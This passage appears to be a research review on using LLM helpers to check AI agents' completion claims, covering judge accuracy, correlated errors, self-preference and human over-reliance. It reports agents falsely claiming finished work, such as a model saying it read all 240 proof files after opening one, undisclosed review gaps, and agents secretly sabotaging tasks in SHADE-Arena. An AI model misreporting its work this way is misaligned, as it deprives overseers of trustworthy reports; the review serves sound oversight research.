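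Judges can also label too many runs as failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a mid-sized open model, Mistral-24B, on 660 τ-bench runs, of which 64 were successful. It labelled 99% of the runs as failures, so a rater who copied its verdicts would catch almost every failure but also reject almost every success. Its confidence scores did not help separate failures from successes (AUROC 0.433), while counting the steps in each run reached 0.716. In most of these failures, the agent stopped and handed over to a human, so they resemble honest failures more than false claims. The best single signal on these runs (0.787) came from the agent's internal activations, which a rater cannot access.

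### Checking one requirement at a time

Judges do much better with narrow questions. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) split each task into "grading notes", short statements of what the agent had to do, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". A GPT-4.1 judge received the record and one note at a time and decided whether the agent had met it. They ran the judge several times and took the majority answer. Their prompt required the judge to mark a note as incomplete whenever the record lacked the tool call that note required, however good the agent's answer was.

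With GPT-5 as the agent, the judge agreed closely with a human rater, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 on airline tasks from τ²-bench and 0.92 on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders. For other agents, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. The lowest values occurred when GPT-4.1 was both agent and judge, perhaps because the model made the same errors in both roles. Each figure is based on only 27 to 42 notes, and Chong and colleagues counted a note as agreement whenever the human rater found it ambiguous.

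The result is surprising given Advani's, because both studies used τ²-bench tasks and some of Advani's judges also knew which actions were required. Chong and colleagues asked about those actions separately and forbade the judge to accept a claim in place of a tool call, and both changes make a confident closing message less likely to sway the judge. The samples also differed, because Advani selected false successes, which are hard by design, while Chong and colleagues drew random samples that would have included many easy cases. A judge can reach high agreement on such a sample and still miss most of the false claims in it.

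*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, to grade agents in November 2026 on everyday jobs such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails, listings and vouchers. The judge is itself an agent. It opens the files that the tested agent created or changed and grades one true-or-false criterion per turn.

People graded a sample of the same criteria without seeing the judge's answers, which gave 278 decisions with a usable human label. The judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people marked as failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that people marked as passed. Its catch rate in this sample was 84% and its false-alarm rate was 8%, with a kappa of 0.75.

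The catch rate for the whole benchmark could be considerably lower than 84%, because Koc and colleagues chose the sample partly by the judge's verdict. If failed criteria are over-represented, the judge's missed failures look rarer than they are. The safety criteria allow a rough check because 94% of them passed across the benchmark. In the sample, people disagreed with 3 of the judge's 84 passes on safety and confirmed 10 of its 17 fails. Weighting these rates by how often the judge passes and fails safety criteria across the benchmark gives a catch rate of only about 50%. Three missed failures are too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation suggests that 84% is too high for work that meets most criteria.

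Koc and colleagues did not have people grade whole submissions. In a separate check, 40 unchanged submissions were judged repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. The criteria also concern the work and its result, so the 12 wrongly passed criteria are not 12 missed false completion claims.

### When the evidence is a missing step

Narrow checking works best when the judge can compare a statement directly with a fact. In *CARGO*, Chhabra, Patel and Medrano (2026) planted errors in short answers from a technical-support assistant. When an answer contradicted a fact in the prompt, such as the case number, two open models caught 50 and 49 of 50 errors. When the answer followed the wrong procedure, the same models caught 10 and 8 of 50.

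The larger model found 10 of the 26 answers with a missing step. It found none of the 10 with a reversed conclusion (such as "not eligible" for "eligible") and none of the 14 that applied the wrong policy. Whenever it missed an error, it explained that nothing in the known facts contradicted the answer. According to the prompt, the facts were incomplete, so a missing detail was not evidence of an error. The model wrongly applied this rule to the procedure itself as well as to details such as dates.

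Chhabra and colleagues then imitated a careful annotation process. Two copies of the larger model independently followed written guidelines that included a worked example of exactly this kind of error, and a third copy settled disagreements. The models found 3 of the 10 faulty procedures and made no mistakes on the other 30 items. A rater therefore can't count on a chatbot to catch such errors just because it has been given the developer's instructions.

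The support answers were only about 24 words long and were not completion claims, but the lamp refund poses a similar problem. The record contains no line stating that the agent failed to register the return. The helper has to notice that the necessary call is missing and treat its absence as evidence against the claim, which is safe only if the helper knows the record is complete. If the rater pastes an excerpt, the call could be in the part left out, and a helper that assumes it is there will pass the report.

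Adding an example of a good answer can make a judge's ratings worse. When Chhabra and colleagues gave the judges a reference answer about a different customer's case, in the usual way, the judges rejected all 50 correct answers because the names and numbers did not match, even when the prompt also included the correct facts. Developers often include worked examples in rating guidelines, so a rater who pastes these in without explaining what they are for may get the same result.

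### What a helper needs

For the lamp item, a helper would need the complete record, including the tools' replies, and an assurance that nothing is missing. It would also need a separate question for each statement in the final report, and the rule that a statement without a matching call is false, however confidently the agent makes it. To detect that the agent had returned the wrong item, it would need the customer's request and the shop's policy.

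Even then, the helper could be wrong about the final state. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that reads only the record cannot tell whether the database changed. The GPT-6.1 Sol judge in *ShellBench* could open the agent's files, but a chatbot in another browser tab usually has only the text the rater pasted.

A stronger model may make up for some of this. The newest of Advani's five judges was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *ShellBench* already tests Sonnet 5.5 as an agent, so 0.65 is not necessarily the limit for current chatbots. But GPT-4.1, which is older than Sonnet 4.5, did well when given grading notes and a strict rule about tool calls, which suggests that how the question is asked matters at least as much as the model's age. *ShellBench* cannot show which matters more, because its judge had a newer model, narrow criteria and access to the files all at once.

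Preparing such a check takes much of the time that delegation is supposed to save, because exporting the full record, splitting the report into separate claims and working out what each one requires is already a good part of the verification. A rater who pastes the log and asks whether the agent did the job is using something much closer to Advani's whole-record prompt, with which the best of five judges scored 0.576.

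## Whether the helper shares the errors of the agent being rated

A helper and the agent it checks are both language models, and they may come from the same company. The helper might accept the lamp refund, as the agent did, for any of three reasons, which are easily lumped together as shared optimism but call for different remedies.

The helper may be swayed by how a claim is worded. "I have refunded $48 to your card" sounds like a completed task, whichever model wrote it. The two models may also make the same mistake because they learned from similar data. For instance, both might mistake opening an order for registering a return. Or the helper may show self-preference, which means rating text from itself or a related model above equally good text from other sources.

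| Cause | False claims the helper would miss | What should reduce the misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surface signs | Those that look finished, from any agent | Neutral wording, or hiding the closing message |
| Shared mistakes | Those resting on a mistake the helper would have made itself | A helper that makes different mistakes |
| Self-preference | More from its own family than equally hard ones from other families | A helper from another family |

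### Confident wording sways unrelated models

The clearest evidence that surface signs sway the models comes from Advani's rewriting experiment. GPT-4o's confident announcements swayed GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 equally often, though self-preference should have made GPT-4o easier to sway because it was reading its own prose. However, a sample of 45 could hide a moderate difference.

Advani's five judges came from four companies, and none was good at telling false successes from true ones. A helper can therefore miss an agent's false claims even when the two run on models from different families. But each result combines agents that ran on different models, so it doesn't show whether a judge did worse on agents from its own model family.

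The record of tool calls can also mislead a judge. On AppWorld's hard tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 51 calls on average, while those that admitted failure made 34. A judge that mistakes activity for progress would favour the false claims on these tasks. Advani also suggests that unfounded claims are easier to pass off in the music and notes apps, where tasks mostly involve reading, than in the shopping app, where the agent has to place an order.

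Assertive wording affects people too. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier work in which such wording made answers look more factual without making them so. A hurried rater might therefore accept some of the same false claims as the helper, for the same reason. But surface signs are probably not the whole explanation, because three quarters of the verdicts in the rewriting experiment did not change.

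### Different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, HuggingFace's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). For the third, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions in 1,800 combinations.

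On the multiple-choice questions, they looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. Leaving out correct answers matters because two accurate models agree most of the time by being right. On Helm, the average pair agreed on 60% of these questions, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On HuggingFace, where most questions have more options, the average pair agreed on 42.3%, and random choice would give 12.7%.

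Even unrelated test-takers would tend to pick the same wrong option more often than if they chose at random, because question writers try to make wrong options plausible and some are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share an error. But models differed in how much they agreed, and Kim and colleagues used a regression to find out what predicted the differences.

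More accurate models had more similar errors. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions both got wrong. Sharing a company added 2 percentage points, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added 13 to 14. On HuggingFace, a shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture 8, more than the 5 points added by the same increase in accuracy. For the CV ratings, the effect of a shared company was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

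A rater who avoids the agent's own model family will probably still choose another highly capable chatbot, so much of the overlap in errors may remain. Choosing a model from a different company also doesn't guarantee different errors. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

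For a pass-or-fail verdict, agreement on joint errors is not informative, because there is only one way to be wrong. What matters is how often two models err on the same item. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on an older measure of this called error consistency:

*k* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Here *o* is the observed share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *e* is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items by chance. If they match on 90%, *k* is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Both then err on 5% of items instead of 1%, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 50% of the time instead of 10%.

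Goel and colleagues extended the measure to distinguish different wrong answers and account for the models' probabilities. They used it to test whether nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Each of 39 models answered 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

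Judge models gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

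A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so a wrong answer that matches it will look right. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied it, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This can happen even if the judge doesn't prefer the writing of related models.

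Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each group. If this trend continues, choosing a helper from another company will offer less protection against shared errors as models get better.

These results concern exam questions, and they probably apply to some false completion claims better than others. Suppose a shop's policy forbids refunds on opened lamps, but the agent misreads it, issues the refund and reports that it followed the policy. A helper that misreads the policy in the same way will pass the report. If the agent instead reports a return but never made the call to process it, the failure may not have come from a mistaken belief about the shop, so a shared misunderstanding is a less obvious reason for the helper to miss the false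 claim.

### Do models miss more of their own family's errors?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models as both solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. The models judged their own solutions, those of other models in their family and those of models from other families, and the researchers compared the verdicts with the true answers.

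Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that the more similar two models' solutions were in content and wording, the more often one model accepted the other's errors, even when the models came from different families.

One study measures a checker's usefulness by its "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share that were correct before checking. Suppose 60% of an agent's completion claims are true, and a helper accepts 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Of the accepted claims, 0.54 / 0.66 = 82% are true, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the helper instead accepts 60% of the false claims, only 69% of the accepted claims are true and the gain falls to 9 points. In the study, gains were largest when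 the checker came from a different model family and smallest when models checked their own solutions.

One possible reason is that strong models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1 to 2% of those from two older model families. If an error remains in a Qwen3 solution, Qwen3 has usually missed it in one check already and may well miss it in another.

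Strong models' errors are also harder for any checker to find, which complicates the comparison between families. When a strong model checks its own work, all the errors are a strong model's, whereas solutions from other families include weaker models' more obvious errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked difficult mathematics by all three models. Gemini was worst at finding errors in its own work, but GPT-5 was also worst at finding errors in Gemini's work, so Gemini's result need not reflect self-preference. All three most easily caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model.

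### Self-preference after controlling for quality

Interest in self-preference grew after Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. But a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing the score a judge gives its own response with a "gold" judgment of the response's quality, so that deserved high scores don't count as self-preference. A judge may still pick its own wrong answer simply because it finds the question hard.

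In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control to test whether judges favour their own answers. For questions on which a judge had given an inferior answer, they measured the probability that it would choose that answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, a preference for its own work could not explain the original choice.

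On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62% and other models' wrong answers about 43%, a self-preference of 19 points, measured on only 50 questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 35.5% and 35.2%, a difference of only 0.3 points. Across four reproduced sets of experiments with 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

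When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 summarisation experiment, GPT-4 chose inferior summaries more often when other models had written them than when it had written them itself. The remaining bias was mostly in certain models, particularly the larger Qwen2.5 models, and asking judges to reason step by step did not reliably reduce it. These figures are only a rough guide to current helpers, because the tested models are now old and a rater usually judges a single report without a better one to compare it with.

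A test with newer models removed differences in writing style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, repeating the task 30 times. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and each judge's severity, the average advantage was 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With all ten judges included, the advantage was 0.18 points, but it was no longer significant when the analysis allowed the effect to differ between judges.

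Telling the judges who had made a selection did change their scores. On a seven-point scale, selections labelled "your own" averaged 4.9 and those labelled as another language model's averaged 4.5, regardless of who had made them. A rater who tells the helper that the report comes from another AI may therefore make it slightly stricter. That is an inference from a creative task with no correct answers, and a lower score need not mean that the helper finds more false claims. The experiment also included no writing to judge, so it cannot rule out a preference for a familiar writing style.

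### A helper can skip part of the record

Checking a long agent log is a review task, and agents often do such tasks incompletely. Smyth and colleagues measured this with OverclaimBench, a set of five reviews: a security audit, a cloud infrastructure check, a release check, a review of mathematical proofs, and a review of a software team's backlog. Each contains 100 to 519 files and one to four planted defects. The files fit into the context window of every proprietary model they tested, so context length did not prevent these agents from reading everything.

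Twelve models each did every review 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three reviews involving code, which left 1,140 runs. A program counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the final reports with lists of the untouched files. Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed full coverage, 27.5% did not disclose the gap and 19.6% admitted it.

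Smyth and colleagues found that 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading, counting both false claims and undisclosed gaps. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proof files but reported that it had read all 240 in full.

| What the agent did | Share of planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
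| Falsely claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left the gap undisclosed | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of those that touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, so the false claims did not cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their context, and 1.8% when they had not. The mix of tasks also contributed to the higher miss rate among agents that admitted an incomplete review, because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. Still, a reader who sees such an admission knows that more checking is necessary.

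These rates may not apply to other work, since Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to demand thorough reading and tried them out mainly on Claude Opus. The judge also belongs to the same model family as three of the tested agents. It gave the same verdict eight times in a row on 91.1% of the incomplete reviews, but any bias towards models in its own family could be as consistent.

OverclaimBench tested agents reviewing documents and code, not helpers checking another agent's claims, but we can reasonably infer that a helper may also overclaim its own verification. For example, a rater might give a helper a folder of logs and ask it to check every statement in the agent's final report. The helper might open only some of the logs, find no contradiction and answer that it had verified everything. If the report contains a false claim, the rater then has two false claims to catch, and the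 helper's answer makes the agent's claim look more credible.

The risk is probably lower when the rater pastes the complete log into the chat, because the helper does not have to open any files. But the helper may still not check the text it has been given. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, and in some runs it restated the faulty step correctly and approved the proof. In those runs it also claimed to have checked the proof line by line, which should have exposed the error. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reproduced the usual version instead of checking the one it was given. A helper might likewise assume that a refund log contains the usual return call.

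A helper's oversights do the most harm when the agent has the same ones. In two runs that Smyth and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-terra reviewed the same payments service, and neither opened the file with a defect in its account balance calculation. If one had been the agent and the other its helper, the helper would have missed the defect too. The researchers chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs do not show how often models from different companies skip the same files.

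In another 1,200 runs with six models, half of the agents had to share the reading with subagents (further model instances that each read part of the material), and the other half were not allowed to. Using subagents raised the share of defects found from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews were more often misleading with subagents (93.8%) than without (80.7%), but there were far fewer of them, so the share of all runs with a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31%.

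### How to separate the causes

Self-preference is probably the least important of the three causes for a rater who copies a helper's verdict. Most of it disappears in studies that control for quality and difficulty, and judges from several companies miss false successes anyway. The evidence is most direct for surface signs, because rewording the closing message changed verdicts on agents' work. The evidence for shared mistakes covers many more models but comes mostly from exam questions. Using another company's chatbot is therefore a sensible precaution, but it would not make the check independent.

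To isolate a model family's leniency towards its own agents, an experiment must have helpers from several families each judge agents from all of those families, and use state checks to establish whether the agents' completion claims are true. The following catch rates are invented.

| | False claims by agent A | False claims by agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Helper A | 40% | 60% |
| Helper B | 45% | 65% |

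Both helpers' catch rates are 20 points lower on agent A than on agent B, so helper A's lower rate on its own family's agent is no sign of family leniency. The average catch rate is the same for same-family and cross-family pairs. If helper A caught only 30% of agent A's false claims, the same-family average would be 5 points lower than the cross-family average. With 100 false claims from each agent, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so detecting a 5-point difference would take several times as many claims.

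The helpers would also have to judge true claims, so that the researchers could measure false alarms. To separate leniency toward a model from the same family from shared mistakes, the researchers could have each helper's model attempt the same tasks. They could then check whether the helper misses more false claims on tasks where its model fails in the same way as the agent. An unrelated model could rewrite all the final reports in one neutral style to reduce the influence of wording.

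None of the studies above ran this experiment with agents. Lu and colleagues came closest, but they tested single answers and left multi-turn tasks to future work. Advani's collection already contains hundreds of false successes by agents from several model families, so a first version of the experiment would mainly require new verdicts from the helpers.

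## What raters add when they read a helper's verdict

A rater who copies a helper's verdict adds nothing to it. Reading the record after asking the helper lets a rater correct the helper's mistakes, but the rater may also give up a correct judgment because the helper disagrees. No study appears to have measured these effects with agents' completion claims. The closest evidence comes from fact-checking, where researchers at Google DeepMind varied how much of a language model's output raters saw.

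### Ten versions of one task

For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written in reply to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. They then trained a model to check the sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the model 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the model's confidence.

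Over the whole set, the model was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters from Prolific were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right about 60% of the time and unassisted raters 67.3%. These 280 sentences are the better guide to rating agents, because LLM judges also struggle to tell whether an agent completed a whole task.

To find out whether the model could still help people with these sentences, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72. Each rater worked with only one version of the page (a between-subjects design), so experience with one version could not affect how a rater used another. One group worked alone. The other nine saw different parts of the model's output:

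- Two groups saw no conclusions, only the search results, either alone or with the quotations the model had selected as evidence.
- Six groups saw various combinations of the evidence, the reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score.
- One group saw a "debate", meaning two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

All ten groups could search the web themselves. A tutorial and the page both warned the assisted raters that the model made mistakes.

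### Where the model was wrong

Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance by comparing assisted and unassisted raters on the sentences where the model's verdict was wrong. Assisted raters had over-relied on the model if they did worse than the unassisted group. The comparison is necessary because sentences that a model gets wrong are often hard for people too, so assisted raters might have made just as many errors without seeing the verdict.

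| What raters saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 43% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% |
| Verdict and confidence | at least about 78% | about 53% |

The figures marked "about" follow from the paper's regression results, because Jain and colleagues give those accuracies only in a chart. All three drops below 61.5% were statistically significant.

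Compared with unassisted raters, those who saw the model's verdict and reasoning were about 15 percentage points more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, they were about 18 points less accurate and did worse than random guessing. These effects largely cancelled out in the overall accuracy, which was 69.8% with assistance and 67.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

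Showing only the verdict, without reasons or a confidence score, did not significantly lower accuracy on these sentences. But the largest estimated effect among the milder forms of assistance was almost as large as the effect of showing the verdict with a confidence score, so the experiment doesn't establish that showing only the verdict is harmless. The difference between a verdict with reasons and one without may matter little in practice, because chatbots usually give reasons with their answers.

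Search results with evidence were the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3%. This gain is less certain than the harm from verdicts with reasoning, because its p-value was 0.023 and one such result could easily be luck when comparing nine forms of assistance. Search results alone and the debate made no clear difference, whether the model was right or wrong. Raters may have ignored them, since the debate page had twice as much text as any other.

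Evidence without a verdict may be safer because a model can find the right passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the passage can draw a different one. Jain and colleagues note that such errors also complicate their measure, which counts the assistance as wrong whenever the final verdict is wrong, even if the evidence was sound.

### Higher accuracy, fewer false claims caught

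For completion claims, a helper's effect on overall accuracy can hide its effect on the catch rate. Suppose 20 of 100 completion claims are false, and a helper catches 25% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones, which is roughly the quality of the best whole-record verdicts in Advani's test. Suppose also that raters of agents respond to right and wrong verdicts as the fact-checkers did. A rater who sees the verdict with its reasoning then catches 0.25 × 86% + 0.75 × 43%, or about 54%, of the false claims. The same calculation gives the other figures.

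| How the rater works | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 64% | 30% | 69% |
| Copies the helper | 25% | 10% | 77% |
| Sees verdict and reasoning, then decides | 54% | 18% | 76% |
| Sees only search results and evidence | 68% | 22% | 76% |

Raters who copy the helper's verdict have the highest accuracy but by far the lowest catch rate. The helper is right on nine in ten true claims but wrong on three in four false ones, so most of its mistakes are on false claims, which the developer pays raters to find. Raters who read the verdict and then decide for themselves catch twice as many false claims as those who copy it, but fewer than those who never consult the helper.

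These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how raters of agent logs respond to a helper's verdict. The direction of the effect depends less on the exact values. If a helper misses most false claims and its wrong verdicts mislead raters more than its right ones help them, raters who read its verdicts will catch fewer false claims, even as their overall accuracy rises.

### Practice and pay did not remove the harm

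Jain and colleagues later ran another wave with the same pool of raters, who by then had practice. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen to 74.1%, and showing raters evidence no longer improved it significantly. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score were 70.0% accurate, significantly worse than those who worked alone. Participants could join more than one version, so this comparison is less well controlled than the first. The result is still plausible, because a skilled rater has less to learn from a mediocre model and more correct judgments to abandon. Developers who hire experts therefore can't assume that the experts' skill will protect them from a helper's mistakes.

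Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem either. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences that the model got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the verdict with its reasoning still did significantly worse than unassisted raters offered the same bonus, with an estimated accuracy of only about 40% in the regression. Jain and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, which found that bonuses reduced over-reliance.

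Reading any version of the assistance also made raters slower than those who worked alone. Raters who consult a helper to save time may therefore be tempted to skip the reading and copy the answer, which is much faster.

### Suggested labels pull annotators towards the model

An annotator can over-rely on a model without reading any argument from it. Psychologists call this anchoring, a bias towards the first plausible answer a person sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested for it with 410 Prolific workers who labelled quotations from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotations about COVID-19 and vaccination, with or without suggestions from GPT-4.

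A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on how the page presented the suggestions. All five chose 8% without suggestions and 38% when the page highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance. Saying that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 occurrences to 19.

Annotators who saw suggestions spent an average of 66 to 79 seconds on each quotation, compared with 54 seconds for those who didn't, although they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident in their work and failed test questions about as often as the others. A developer who checked only for rushing or inattention would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

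Schroeder and colleagues then used the raters' labels to grade GPT-4, the model that had made the suggestions. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds, was 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted raters and 0.79 against those of raters who had seen its suggestions. If raters consult a helper and the developer later uses their verdicts to test an LLM judge from the same model family, the judge could look much better than it is.

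These themes are a matter of interpretation, so the shift towards GPT-4 does not prove that the assisted labels were worse. Whether an agent registered a return has a definite answer, which gives a careful rater a stronger basis for overruling a helper. But the fact-checking results suggest that having a definite answer does not protect raters enough when a helper gives plausible reasons for a wrong verdict.

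Anchoring also varies between projects. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first reviewed a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts and later labelled texts without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly without the labels, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. With two annotators, the test is too small to rule out a strong anchoring effect, but a team might still prefer suggested labels because they save time.

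A developer can get a model's opinion without letting it influence a rater's first judgment. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled what texts in several languages reveal about the speaker, showed annotators the model's answer only after they had committed to their own. The model sometimes found labels that people had overlooked, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who remarks that a dish doesn't look vegetarian. A rater checking an agent's work could likewise submit a first verdict, see the helper's objections and then revise the verdict, and the developer would have both versions.

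### Reviewing only what a judge has flagged

Many developers openly use a model as a first filter and ask people to review what it flags. Pisupati and colleagues did this in *Counsel* to save annotators' time. Their LLM judges examined each step that customer-service and coding agents took and explained any error they found. Annotators received only trajectories in which at least one judge had flagged an error. They could read the whole trajectory but rated only the flagged steps.

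The annotators rejected 287 of 1,131 flags (25%) as false alarms, which improved the output considerably. They judged that another 289 identified a real error but gave poor reasons for it. Their review could not show how many errors the judges had missed, because nobody examined the steps without flags. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

When two models judged the same coding agent, annotators confirmed 48 error locations flagged by GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort and 34 flagged by Qwen3. Qwen3 must have missed at least 14 of the errors that GPT-OSS-120B found, and both models may have missed many more. If Qwen3 had been the only filter, no annotator would have had to consider the steps it missed.

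When reviewers see only the reports a judge flags, the final catch rate is the judge's catch rate multiplied by the share of its correct flags that reviewers uphold, so it can't exceed the judge's own. Suppose a judge flags 5 of 20 false completion claims and 8 of 80 true ones. Perfect reviewers would dismiss the 8 false alarms and uphold the 5 correct flags, but the other 15 false claims would pass without a person looking at them. Reviewers can discover these misses only if they also check some unflagged reports.

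A rater who delegates privately can create the same filter. If the rater asks a chatbot to list problems in a log, the rater may check every listed item carefully and honestly but never check the refund call that the chatbot left out.

### The case for allowing helpers

People and models can still do better together than either does alone. Jain and colleagues accepted the model's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of human raters for the other 15% of sentences. With raters who worked alone, this scored 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 84.7% for a majority vote on every sentence. With raters who saw search results and evidence, it scored 91.3%. Such gains are unusual. A 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Jain and colleagues cite, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

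The evidence may account for little of the last two points. Some of the raters who saw it had practice from earlier experiments, while the 89.3% came from the first wave. When raters in both conditions had practice, the combined system reached 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate it. Sending people the sentences on which the model was weak produced a more dependable gain.

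That division of labour requires a model whose confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested it with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 Prolific participants on eight test sets, including SHADE-Arena, which contains logs of agents that may have secretly sabotaged their task. The model alone was right on 68.9% of the questions, the participants' majority votes were right on 49.9%, and the best combination reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. On the three sets about deception, the model's confidence predicted whether its answer was right no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50), so it could not be used to choose which questions to send to people.

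Xu and colleagues also showed participants the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where its confidence was low. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The researchers call this over-reliance, but it isn't by the DeepMind measure, because participants did no worse than they had alone. The result does suggest that participants mostly adopted the model's correct answers and seldom found its mistakes. They also tended to trust the first suggestion even when the second was right.

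Splitting questions into smaller parts, divided between people and the model, helped with some subjects but failed on all three deception sets. The model split up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving deceptively. A helper could fail in the same way on the lamp refund if it produces questions about the customer, the order and the price but none about whether the agent registered the return.

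A developer that knows raters use a helper can design around these weaknesses by hiding the helper's verdict, recording the rater's first answer, or deciding which items a person must check alone. When raters delegate secretly, the developer can do none of this, and it cannot tell which verdicts reflect a person's judgment.

### From checking sentences to checking logs

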